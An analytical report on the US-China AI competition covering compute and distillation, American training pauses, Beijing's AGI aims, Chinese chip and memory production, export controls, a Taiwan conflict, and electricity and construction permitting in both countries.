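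According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. By Scott Alexander's rule of thumb, ten times the compute gives a lead of one to two years, but the measured lag is closer to six months. Under the same rule, a six-month lead requires only 1.8 to 3.2 times the compute, so something has offset a roughly three- to sixfold difference in compute.

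Part of the explanation may be that the comparison leaves out chips that Chinese companies smuggle or rent abroad. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a whole AI ecosystem more than any single training run. The gap between models therefore understates the American advantage in using AI.

Chinese companies also copy methods. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several rivals produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less compute. But American companies can copy too, because Chinese companies publish detailed papers. Epoch AI doubts that copying could make up for a tenfold difference in compute, partly because the follower needs perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader keeps improving during that time.

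Talent is harder to assess. Kyle Chan's testimony for Brookings notes that as many as half of the researchers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, were Chinese in 2022. But a junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. So talent probably does not explain why the gap is small today. It could matter more by the 2040s, because a researcher who stays in China now may train others for decades. MeriTalk reports that Stanford's index finds America has become less able to attract AI talent from abroad.

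Epoch AI considers the remaining explanation, distillation (training one model on another's answers), the most convincing. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of DeepSeek-R1's answers were enough to transfer much of its ability to other models, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. Epoch guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap "several times", which is about the size of the factor left to explain.

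If distillation accounts for a factor of three, it saves Chinese companies about six to eleven months by the rule of thumb. Stopping it completely could then widen a six-month gap to 12 to 17 months, if those companies found no substitute. That is in the lower half of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic thinks possible if Washington also closes the loopholes in its export controls. But both inputs are guesses, and nobody has shown that American companies could stop distillation completely.

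Distillation has limits. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5% on graduate-level science questions, but when DeepSeek distilled it into smaller models, a fairly large one scored 62.1% and the smallest scored 33.8%. Reasoning skills also seem to require a model to learn from its own trial and error, which takes compute. Distillation can bring a follower close to the leader but not past it.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reported large distillation campaigns, and Anthropic has named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Chan accepts that the campaigns are serious but thinks they explain only part of China's progress, because Chinese companies publish real inventions that American researchers recognise. One is DeepSeek's sparse attention, a way to process long texts with less computation, which Z.ai has adopted.

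Outsiders cannot tell whether Kimi K3 was distilled from American models, because Moonshot has not disclosed its training data or how it collected them, according to NVIDIA's page for the model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the model's weakness at hacking. This is plausible because the public versions of American models have safeguards against hacking requests and so provide fewer examples to copy. But Moonshot may simply have given hacking a low priority.

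### Whether the American pauses narrowed the gap

American companies slowed down several times between July and September 2026. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. In September it paused training of its most capable models indefinitely and shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

At the recent pace of 14 points a year, a two-week pause would lower a score on the capability index by about half a point. That is too little to detect, since the 90% interval for Kimi K3's preliminary score is more than 4 points wide. The best American score also kept rising despite the pauses. In July, scaling01 predicted that talk of China catching up would end once OpenAI and Anthropic released the models they were holding back. In September, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which scored 167 on the index, against about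 155.5 for Kimi K3. That difference equals about ten months of progress at the recent pace. The comparison is rough, because Chinese companies have released other models since July, but it does not support the idea that the gap has closed.

A longer pause might have more effect, depending on what the American companies stop. If they stop releasing models but keep training them, the gap would appear to shrink while actually growing, and Chinese developers would have no new American models to distil. If they stop training, China could catch up, but its progress would slow as it approached the American level and had less left to copy. A six-month halt in American training would probably erase much of the lead but not put China far ahead.

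### Whether Beijing seeks AGI

China might not be trying to win the race to build AGI. Chan thinks its policymakers want a general-purpose tool rather than AGI, and writes in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* that Chinese companies are competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products. American companies, by contrast, are betting that superior hardware will produce transformative capabilities, according to *Two Loops* (2026) by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China.

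The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* disagrees. It traces the pursuit of AGI to the 2017 national AI plan, which called for theory and models of "general" AI. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. The city's 2023 measures mentioned exploring new paths towards AGI, and Shanghai launched its own AGI programme in April 2025. That month Xi told the Politburo, the party's top leadership, to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. Jamestown interprets the subsequent AI Plus programme as making general AI part of the plan for modernising the country.

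The evidence that China seeks AGI is much stronger for local governments than for Beijing. Jamestown acknowledges that Xi did not use the term in his 2018 speech on AI, and it calls his 2025 remarks a "tacit endorsement" and the abilities in AI Plus "AGI-adjacent". The Chinese phrase that it translates as AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, which is what Chan says Beijing wants. When Inner Mongolia and Anhui held contests in "general artificial intelligence" in 2023, the contests were about industrial applications. A government can want the best general models for its factories without expecting AI that replaces most office workers.

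Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Chan names Wu and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as exceptions in an industry that discusses AGI less than its American counterpart does, but their companies are among China's strongest developers. Tang Jie of Z.ai said before April 2026 that China's gap with the United States might be widening.

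Spending is better evidence of China's AI ambitions than speeches are. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four largest American cloud companies planned about $650 billion for 2026 alone. Alibaba has less money and fewer chips available to buy, so the gap reflects its constraints as well as its ambitions. The government's choices are stronger evidence. When Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing limited imports to protect Chinese chipmakers. A government that expected AGI within two years and thought everything depended on it would probably have bought every chip it could.

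This is evidence against a sprint to AGI but not against a long-term ambition to build it, since a domestic chip industry would be a sensible first step. Beijing probably funds research that might lead to AGI and lets its companies pursue it, but has not yet given up other goals to get there first. That would put China at a disadvantage if AGI comes in 2027 or 2028, but would matter much less if it comes in the 2030s, because the government could still change its priorities after seeing what American systems do.

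### Signs of a change of aim

The clearest sign that Beijing is seeking AGI would be an order for Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei to hand over much of their compute to a single project, because this would slow the AI adoption that Beijing's current plans call for. Buying as many foreign chips as possible, even though this would hurt Chinese chipmakers, would be almost as strong a sign.

A national plan could also name AGI as a goal, with a definition, a date and a budget. Epoch AI already sees signs in the latest five-year plan that China is moving towards a bigger push for AGI. But Chinese plans name many priorities, so a mention of AGI without money or chips committed to it would be weak evidence that Beijing is pursuing it.

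If Beijing thought Chinese companies were close to AGI, it would probably stop them from publishing their best models' weights. But secrecy would be hard to interpret, because companies can also withhold weights for commercial reasons. Alibaba has recently leaned towards closed releases, perhaps only because it wants its customers to pay.

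## Whether China can make enough AI chips

A national AGI project in China would start short of chips. Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 by Epoch AI's median estimate, and at most 6%. It will make about 1.5 million chips to Nvidia's 5.9 million, each with roughly a seventh of the computing power of an Nvidia chip. The US is also closing the routes through which Chinese companies get Nvidia's chips, so China's long-term position depends mostly on what it can learn to make itself.

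### How an AI chip is made

Engineers design the processor, and a factory (or fab) then builds it in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. A lithography machine prints the pattern for each layer, and the fab etches and fills that layer before printing the next. The finished wafer holds many rectangular pieces called dies. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking thin memory dies. Finally, a packaging company mounts the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on a base with thousands of fine wires, so that data reaches the processor with as little delay as possible.

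China is strongest in design and packaging, the two ends of the chip supply chain. Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu all design AI chips, and Chinese packaging companies have decades of experience because foreign chipmakers outsourced the work to them. CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) lists lithography machines and memory as the hard bottlenecks.

Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, performs 2 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second) in the coarse four-bit arithmetic that many AI models can use. Nvidia's B300 performs 13.5. Nvidia's lead is smaller per dollar. If an Ascend costs $20,000 and a B300 $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, a dollar spent on the B300 buys about 3.4 times as much computing power and the same memory bandwidth, which is the speed at which a chip moves data to and from memory. Memory bandwidth often limits how fast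 a model can write answers.

Software widens the practical gap. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, but it could not complete a training run even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and it went back to Nvidia. Huawei's software may improve now that more Chinese companies have to use it.

### Why lithography is the hardest step

Finer circuits need light with a shorter wavelength. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, some versions of which China can still buy, use light of 193 nanometres, while extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres. To make that light, an EUV machine hits droplets of molten tin with a laser about 50,000 times a second. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and focus the light with extremely smooth mirrors. ASML relies on specialist suppliers for the laser and the mirrors, so China has to reproduce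 both their work and ASML's.

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, relies on DUV machines, so it has to print each fine layer in several passes, which takes longer and creates more chances for defects. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half the density of the TSMC process that will make Nvidia's next chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense through 2030.

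China has built an EUV prototype. China AI Semiconductor (2026), an anonymous tracking site, relays a Reuters report from December 2025 that the machine is in Shenzhen and that people expect its first working chips between 2028 and 2030. The site considers this timeline consistent with ASML's record because it says ASML took about five years to go from prototype to volume production. Five years seems too short, since ASML delivered its first EUV prototypes to research institutes in 2006 and phones with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019. A Chinese programme that took as long would reach the market around 2038. China could well be faster, because it knows that the method works and can hire people who have worked on it, but volume production would still come several years after the first working chip.

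Semafor's *China demonstrates ability to overcome AI compute shortage* mentions a report that a Chinese state-backed company is starting to mass-produce lithography machines. The report sent ASML's shares down. If these are the simpler DUV machines, as seems likely, they would protect SMIC against a cut-off of imports but would not let it print finer circuits.

### How many wafers the same computing power takes

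A fab's yield is the share of its dies that work. Defects land more or less at random, so a large die is more likely to contain one, and yield falls exponentially as dies get bigger. In an example from Epoch AI, a process that yields 70% on 137-square-millimetre phone dies would yield only 12% on 800-square-millimetre dies. Huawei probably considered this when it shrank the dies in its latest chip from about 665 to 400 square millimetres. At the defect rate in Epoch's example, that would raise the yield from 18% to 35%.

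Live Trading News' *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a CNAS estimate that SMIC's yield on 7-nanometre chips was 26% in September 2026, compared with 90% at TSMC. The table combines those yields with each chip's performance, assuming a standard 300-millimetre wafer and two processor dies per chip.

| | Huawei Ascend 950, at SMIC | Nvidia B300, at TSMC |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each die | 400 mm² | about 800 mm² |
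| Dies on a wafer | 143 | 65 |
| Working dies | 37 | 58 |
| Chips per wafer | 19 | 29 |
| Petaflops per chip | 2 | 13.5 |
| Petaflops per wafer | 37 | 395 |
| Wafers needed to match a million B300s | 363,000 | 34,000 |

China therefore needs nearly 11 times as many wafers for the same computing power. SMIC's lower yield raises the number of wafers by a factor of 3.5 and the weaker chip raises it by a factor of nearly 7, while Huawei's smaller dies reduce it by a factor of 2.2. The yields are the least certain inputs. They probably do not refer to these particular dies, and TSMC's 90% looks high for a die as large as Nvidia's. If TSMC's yield were only 60%, the ratio would fall to 7. If SMIC doubled its yield, it would fall to about 5. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concludes from a teardown of a Huawei phone chip that SMIC's newest process would not be viable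 for large data-centre chips at all. Epoch AI thinks Huawei is using the process for the Ascend 950 anyway.

Today, though, Huawei is held back by a shortage of memory, not wafers. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. On the table's figures, 1.5 million Ascend 950s would take about 80,000 wafers, or six weeks of SMIC's 2026 capacity. SMIC has other customers, and it is slow. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes eight months from bare wafer to finished chip, compared with about three for similar chips from TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Even so, SMIC could make several times more Ascend dies than Huawei can get memory for.

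### The shortage of memory

Until recently Huawei used foreign memory. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks in late 2024, just before American controls on them took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The replacement supplier is CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary memory chips. Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026) puts CXMT's capacity at about 290,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, nearly triple what it was two years earlier.

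Only a small part of that is HBM. Borecraft reports that CXMT is shifting about 60,000 wafers a month to HBM, but SemiAnalysis, whose figures Epoch AI uses, expects 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. CXMT has begun making HBM3, which its South Korean rivals first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its early output works, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. At that rate, 30,000 wafers supply as much working memory as 6,000 wafers with no defects.

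Huawei has adapted to the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by selling two versions of the Ascend 950. Half of its 2026 chips will be a version with slower but less scarce memory, which suits processing a user's question. The other version uses HBM and is meant for generating the answer. Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and a smaller Chinese company will supply enough HBM for only 240,000 chips of this second version.

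China's shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) should ease, but this would narrow Nvidia's lead in computing power much less than its lead in memory. Nvidia will have about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory will rise from 2.7 times Huawei's to nine times. If Huawei uses no foreign memory and no substitutes for HBM, Nvidia will therefore have about 200 times as much computing power in 2026 and 100 times as much in 2028.

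### Stacking and linking weaker chips

Huawei hopes to make up for its larger transistors by stacking one layer of them on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It says the stacked layers will match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. The technique suits China, which is good at packaging and can still import most of the bonding machines. But both dies in a stack have to work. In Epoch AI's example, about half of stacked phone chips would work, but only about 1% of stacks of 800-square-millimetre dies would. Huawei's first stacked Ascend AI chip is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia plans to stack much denser dies.

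Linking more chips already works. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend chips and delivers nearly twice the computing power of a 72-chip Nvidia rack. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, judged it more advanced than Nvidia's system in some respects, though it uses far more power per calculation. Huawei's next system, due in late 2026, will link 8,192 chips. On paper it equals about 17 racks of B300s, but traffic between distant chips will have to share connections, so performance will depend heavily on how well programmers keep related work on nearby chips.

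Meituan, a food-delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, one of several claims Cunningham examines in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. The Chinese supercomputer LineShine leads the November 2026 TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers. It is impressive engineering, but the ranking is a weak guide to AI performance because it uses 64-bit arithmetic for scientific problems, and AI models need much less precision.

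Clusters make it possible to train one large model on weak chips, but they do not add to the national supply, since nobody else can use the chips in a cluster. A country that wants AI in every factory and office still has to make or buy more chips.

### Smuggled, rented and licensed chips

Nearly half of China's AI computing power has come from American chips that the US government did not intend it to have. The Institute for Progress estimates that computing power rented abroad accounts for almost a quarter of the total and smuggled chips for another fifth, Hindustan Times reports. Researchers have now found some evidence of smuggling in the published weights of leading Chinese models, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. Numerical patterns in the weights suggest that the developers trained these models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US government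 has never allowed to be sold to China.

Renting was less clearly illegal, because the American rules in force from October 2023 barred companies from exporting advanced chips to other countries for a Chinese company but did not expressly mention selling a Chinese company time on those chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the world's top importers of these chips.

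The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, closed this route in November 2026. Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if the centre will give Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of such chips. The rule also requires licences for chips going to the four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil, with an exception for American companies, and makes it harder for Chinese designers to have chips made abroad.

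The rule may soon delay Chinese models. *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* (Lin) cites a source who thinks it could push Z.ai's GLM-5.5, due in November, into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot said the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it loses all its overseas computing power. But data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and BIS will judge each request separately. Chinese companies may also find middlemen in countries outside the five.

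Restrictions by both Washington and Beijing have closed the licensed route for buying American AI chips. In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*). Sales to China could not exceed half of what Nvidia sold to American customers, and Washington charged a 25% tariff. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, but Beijing was holding back most deliveries. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, when Nvidia said it had stopped shipping, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

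The H200s that Beijing has left in warehouses have about two-thirds as much computing power as all the chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output that year will equal 880,000 H100s, and an H200 calculates as fast as an H100. TrendForce reports that Huawei does not plan to release a chip that beats the H200 until the end of 2027. Chinese regators have also told new data centres with state funding to use only domestic chips. Beijing is accepting slower AI development now in exchange for guaranteed customers for its own chipmakers, though it could still release the H200s if the shortage became too severe.

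### When China might have enough

Forecasts of Chinese self-sufficiency in AI chips differ because some measure Chinese companies' share of the domestic market and others compare Chinese production with demand. The bank UBS thinks domestic companies could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. Goldman Sachs estimates, according to Live Trading News, that Chinese factories can meet only about 8% of the country's demand for such chips. Both could be right, because if China stopped receiving American chips, Chinese companies' share of the domestic market would reach 100% without any increase in SMIC's production.

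| Date | Forecast | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Chinese companies supply nearly 90% of the AI processors sold in China | UBS |
| 2028–2030 | The Shenzhen EUV machine makes its first working chips | Reuters, via China AI Semiconductor |
| To at least 2030 | Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's by three to four years | Epoch AI |
| 2030 | Huawei's output reaches 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output, if memory production grows very fast | Epoch AI |
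| 2031 | Stacked Huawei chips match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process | Huawei |
| Early to late 2030s | China makes large numbers of its own chips, depending on how strictly Washington enforces its controls | AI Futures Project |

None of these forecasts has China matching American production by 2030, though they don't rule it out by 2046. The best AI chips keep improving, so fast that a lag of three to four years, which would be modest in most industries, means several times less computing power per chip. The lag would matter much less if progress at the leading edge slowed, as it may when transistors can no longer shrink.

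China might also have enough chips for its factories long before it has as many as the United States. Under Damon Binder's assumptions about the human brain, AI would need about six million current chips to replace 100 million workers, equivalent to roughly 12 million H100s. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030 alone. Binder's figure is very uncertain, but the comparison suggests that a chip shortage threatens China's chances much more in an early intelligence explosion than in an industrial explosion in the late 2030s.

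### Whether controls delay China or speed it up

The case that controls backfire rests mainly on chipmaking tools. A toolmaker improves its machines by having fabs use them and report what goes wrong. Before October 2022, Chinese fabs had little reason to use inferior Chinese machines when they could buy the best foreign ones. American Affairs argued that the controls changed this, and expected that by 2028 every new fab in China would be able to run with half its tools made domestically.

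Some other evidence is weaker. Chinese chipmakers' profits rose enormously in the first half of 2026, but memory prices were soaring worldwide. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* notes that Chinese capacity for older kinds of chip grew four times faster than world demand between 2014 and 2025. Most of those years came before the October 2022 controls, which suggests that Beijing would have pursued self-sufficiency without them.

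CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by contrast, argues for keeping the export controls because Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia. Epoch AI also finds that the controls have made Huawei's progress harder, slower and more expensive. Restricting memory limits how many chips Huawei can make, and restricting lithography limits how good each chip can be. Even an analyst quoted by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, expected the gap between the best US and Chinese models to last "for quite some time".

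*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the American research firm Rhodium Group in December 2026, estimates how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies in 2030. It covers loose and strict controls, and slow and fast growth in Chinese chipmaking, so the two effects can be weighed against each other.

| | Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Chinese chipmaking grows fast |
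|---|---|---|
| Loose controls | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

If the critics are completely right and strict controls turn slow growth in Chinese chipmaking into fast growth, the United States would have five times China's computing power in 2030, the same lead it would have with loose controls and slow Chinese growth. On these figures, strict controls do not backfire by 2030 even in the worst case. If they speed up Chinese chipmaking only a little, they leave the United States with a much larger lead than loose controls would.

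Jeffrey Ding warns that export controls could backfire later if China built a chip industry that needed nothing from abroad. If China kept buying from Nvidia instead, it would still be vulnerable in 2046. That is the best argument for selling chips, but it requires Beijing to accept the dependence, and its treatment of Nvidia's H200 chips shows that it will not. Controls on chipmaking tools are easier to defend than controls on chips, because they limit what Huawei can make, whereas blocking foreign chips gives it more customers.

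### What a war over Taiwan would do

TSMC makes Nvidia's chips mostly in Taiwan, so a war there would reduce the United States' supply of new chips more than China's. If Taiwanese output stopped and American companies could get only a tenth of their usual supply from factories elsewhere (an illustrative figure), Nvidia's 2026 output would fall from the equivalent of 23 million H100s to 2.3 million, or from 26 times Huawei's output to less than three times. TSMC already makes some advanced chips in Arizona, but new fabs take years to build, and packaging could be a second bottleneck.

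China would lose less from TSMC itself, because American rules already forbid TSMC to make advanced AI chips for Huawei. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 contained TSMC dies because Huawei had obtained about $500 million of wafers through another company in 2024, according to Epoch AI. That supply is nearly used up. China would also lose the Nvidia chips it smuggles and rents. The greater danger is that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands would respond by cutting off everything they still sell to Chinese fabs, including spare parts and chemicals. Most of SMIC's DUV machines are foreign, so its output could fall sharply too.

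Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, so its fabs could not run for long under a blockade, but they could restart if it ended. An invasion might destroy them. If China captured them intact, it would still need ASML's parts and engineers to keep the EUV machines running, and many of TSMC's staff might flee or refuse to work. China might benefit most from the machines themselves, which its engineers could take apart to speed up its own EUV programme.

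Attacking Taiwan shortly before an intelligence explosion would help China little in AI, because the United States already has many more chips. An attack in the 2030s might help more, particularly if Chinese fabs could by then run without foreign parts while the United States still depended on Taiwan. The danger to the United States would then shrink as TSMC and its rivals built more fabs in America, Japan and Europe.

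## Electricity, permits and construction in China and the United States

China generates far more electricity than any other country and is increasing its output faster. It also builds power stations and power lines faster than the United States, because fewer rules stand in the way. People who expect China to win a slow, physical transformation think this advantage applies to building in general, but it is less true of data centres, and China regulates chatbots more strictly than the United States does.

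### What China's power stations produce

China generated about 10,600 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. The Straits Times' *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* puts this at 2.4 times the American figure, and JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), using a slightly different count, puts it at 2.3 times. Per person, the United States still generates about 1.8 times as much as China. But since 2019 China has increased its yearly generation by over 2,500 TWh, and the United States by 221 TWh.

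Reports of how much generating capacity China added in 2025 differ, partly because some leave out coal. Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026) reports more than 430 gigawatts (GW) of new wind and solar capacity. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.) The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026) puts total capacity from all sources at 3,891 GW at the end of the year, up 16.1%, a net increase of about 540 GW.

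| Source | Capacity, end of 2025 | Added in 2025 | Output in 2025 | Average output | Average output as share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal, gas and other thermal | 1,539 GW | 91 GW | 6,327 TWh | 722 GW | 48% |
| Solar | 1,202 GW | 315 GW | 1,173 TWh | 134 GW | 13% |
| Wind | 640 GW | 119 GW | 1,128 TWh | 129 GW | 22% |
| Hydropower | 448 GW | 13 GW | 1,462 TWh | 167 GW | 38% |
| Nuclear | 62 GW | 2 GW | 485 TWh | 55 GW | 90% |
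| All | 3,891 GW | 540 GW | 10,575 TWh | 1,207 GW | 33% |

Average output is a year's production divided by its 8,760 hours. Solar panels produce nothing at night and little under cloud, so 100 GW of them yields only about 13 GW on average. At the rates in the table, the solar, wind, hydro and nuclear plants that China added in 2025 would yield about 73 GW, more than three times what all American data centres drew in 2024. New coal plants could add to the 73 GW, but China increasingly keeps its coal fleet as a reserve, and thermal output fell slightly in 2025 even as thermal capacity grew by 6%.

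China's government expects the country to have 5,400 GW of generating capacity by 2030, according to *Energy system rejig on AI demand* (Zheng, 2026). That would be about 1,500 GW more than at the end of 2025, or 300 GW a year, which is much slower growth than in 2025. Growth has already slowed in 2026. Capacity reached 4,160 GW at the end of October, about 270 GW more than at the start of the year, according to *截至 10 月底，我国累计发电装机容量同比增长 10.9%*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

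JPMorganChase cites a much higher forecast, from BloombergNEF, that China will add more than 3,400 GW by 2030. If the forecast covers the plan's five years, China would have to add 680 GW a year, well above its 2025 record. China often beats its targets (in 2024 it reached its 2030 goal for wind and solar), but it probably won't beat them by that much.

About two-thirds of the planned increase is wind and solar. Xinhua's *China unveils five-year plan for renewable energy development* (2026) gives a 2030 target of over 2,800 GW of combined capacity, producing over 4,000 TWh a year. Around 960 GW of new panels and turbines would raise their average output by about 195 GW.

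### How much of it computing needs

Chinese computing centres used about 170 TWh in 2025, and the official projection for 2030 is around 800 TWh. Global Times compares these figures with Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's estimates for American data centres. All these figures include ordinary data centres as well as those that run AI.

| | Electricity used | Constant load | Share of national electricity |
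|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2025 | 170 TWh | 19 GW | 1.6% |
| China, 2030 (projected) | 800 TWh | 91 GW | 6% |
| United States, 2024 | 192 TWh | 22 GW | 4.7% |
| United States, 2030 (reference case) | 649 TWh | 74 GW | 11.8% |

Computing's electricity use in China would have to grow by 36% a year to reach 800 TWh. This is plausible, since it grew by an average of 39.5% a year over the past three years in the country's eight computing hubs, according to 聯合新聞網's *大陸算力網絡 平均增速39%*. Officials expect China's total electricity demand to rise by some 600 TWh a year, and computing would account for only about a fifth of that increase.

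The government also wants supply in 2030 to exceed peak demand by at least 10%, which would be about 155 GW at today's peak of roughly 1,550 GW. Goldman Sachs forecasts 400 GW, far more than the government has promised.

China's advantage in the price of electricity is smaller than its advantage in quantity. JPMorganChase compares an average of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour in China with 18 cents in the United States, but the American figure is close to what households pay. In Dallas, a major American data-centre market, electricity costs 6 to 8 cents, slightly less than the 7 to 9 cents in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. Silicon Valley is much more expensive, at 15 to 22 cents.

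Electricity is even cheaper in western China. A project in Zhongwei, in the Ningxia region, buys wind and solar power directly for about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Global Times calculates that a site there with 10,000 chips would save 16.4 million yuan (about $2.4 million) a year. But even at $20,000 each, the chips would cost $200 million, so the annual saving would be only about 1% of their price.

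### One power line in each country

China's best wind and sunshine are in the north and west, but most of its people and factories are in the east. Ultra-high-voltage lines connect these regions with little loss of power. The line from Changji in Xinjiang to Guquan in Anhui is about 3,300 kilometres long and can carry 12 GW. Construction began in January 2016, and the line was in service by the end of September 2019.

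A line like this first needs a place in a national plan. pv magazine's *China’s new five-year plan deepens shift toward focus on renewables system* (2026) explains that five-year plans guide investment approvals and land allocation as well as setting goals. State Grid, the state-owned company that runs most of the network, designs the route. Provincial offices check land use and environmental effects, and the central planning agency gives final approval. Residents can comment on the environmental assessment and dispute their compensation, but courts very rarely stop a project that Beijing has approved. Provincial governments are a more serious obstacle. A province at the receiving end may prefer to burn coal in its own power stations, which employ local people and pay local taxes.

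SunZia, a line from New Mexico to Arizona, is about a quarter as long and carries a quarter as much power. Its developers proposed it in 2006 and started building in 2023. The federal government, a state regulator and the courts could each delay the line, and none could overrule all the others. The federal government approved a route in 2015, then had to carry out a second review when the developers changed it. New Mexico's utility regulator rejected the project in 2018 and approved a later application. After construction began, two Native American tribes and two conservation groups sued over the route through an Arizona valley. A lower court dismissed the case, but an appeals court revived it in 2025.

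SunZia took unusually long. The Straits Times reports an International Energy Agency estimate that a transmission line in an advanced economy takes four to eight years. The Chinese example also leaves out years of planning before construction. The difference in build times is still large after allowing for both, and it shows in the size of the two networks. China had 43 ultra-high-voltage lines in July 2026 and plans 15 more by 2030. Global Times puts China's capacity to move power between regions at over 380 GW and cites an estimate of 84 GW for the United States. It calls the American figure about half of China's, though on these numbers it is less than a quarter. The two figures may cover different kinds of line.

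China has been less successful at filling these lines with clean power. Wind and solar supply only about 20% of the electricity the lines carry, according to The News International's *China targets 50% growth in wind and solar power generation by 2030*. A data centre needs reliable power, whether or not it is clean, and coal can provide it at night.

### One data centre in each country

In August 2026 the Inner Mongolian cities of Hohhot and Ulanqab signed deals for 13 computing projects worth 136 billion yuan (about $20 billion) with companies including ByteDance and the chip designer Cambricon. A company building a large data centre there must register the project with the local planning office, pass an energy-efficiency review, get a telecommunications licence and arrange a connection with the grid company. Nationally, new data centres in the main hubs should get at least 80% of their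 power from green sources. But the officials who apply these rules usually want the investment, and neighbours have little power to stop a project.

In the United States, most of the decisions are local. The Digital Gateway in Prince William County, Virginia, would have put dozens of data centres on about 2,100 acres next to a Civil War battlefield. Landowners first applied in 2021. The county board rezoned the land in December 2023, after a hearing that lasted more than 24 hours. Residents sued, and in August 2025 a judge cancelled the rezoning because the county had not given the public proper notice.

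Other American data centres have gone up very quickly. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI put 100,000 Nvidia chips into an empty factory in Memphis, Tennessee, and had them running in 122 days. It parked gas turbines outside for extra electricity and ran them for about a year before the county granted an air-pollution permit. Local rules differ so much that a company that doesn't need a particular site can look for a place where it is welcome. This is much easier for a data centre than for a power line, which has to cross every county on its route.

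### American delays and ways around the grid

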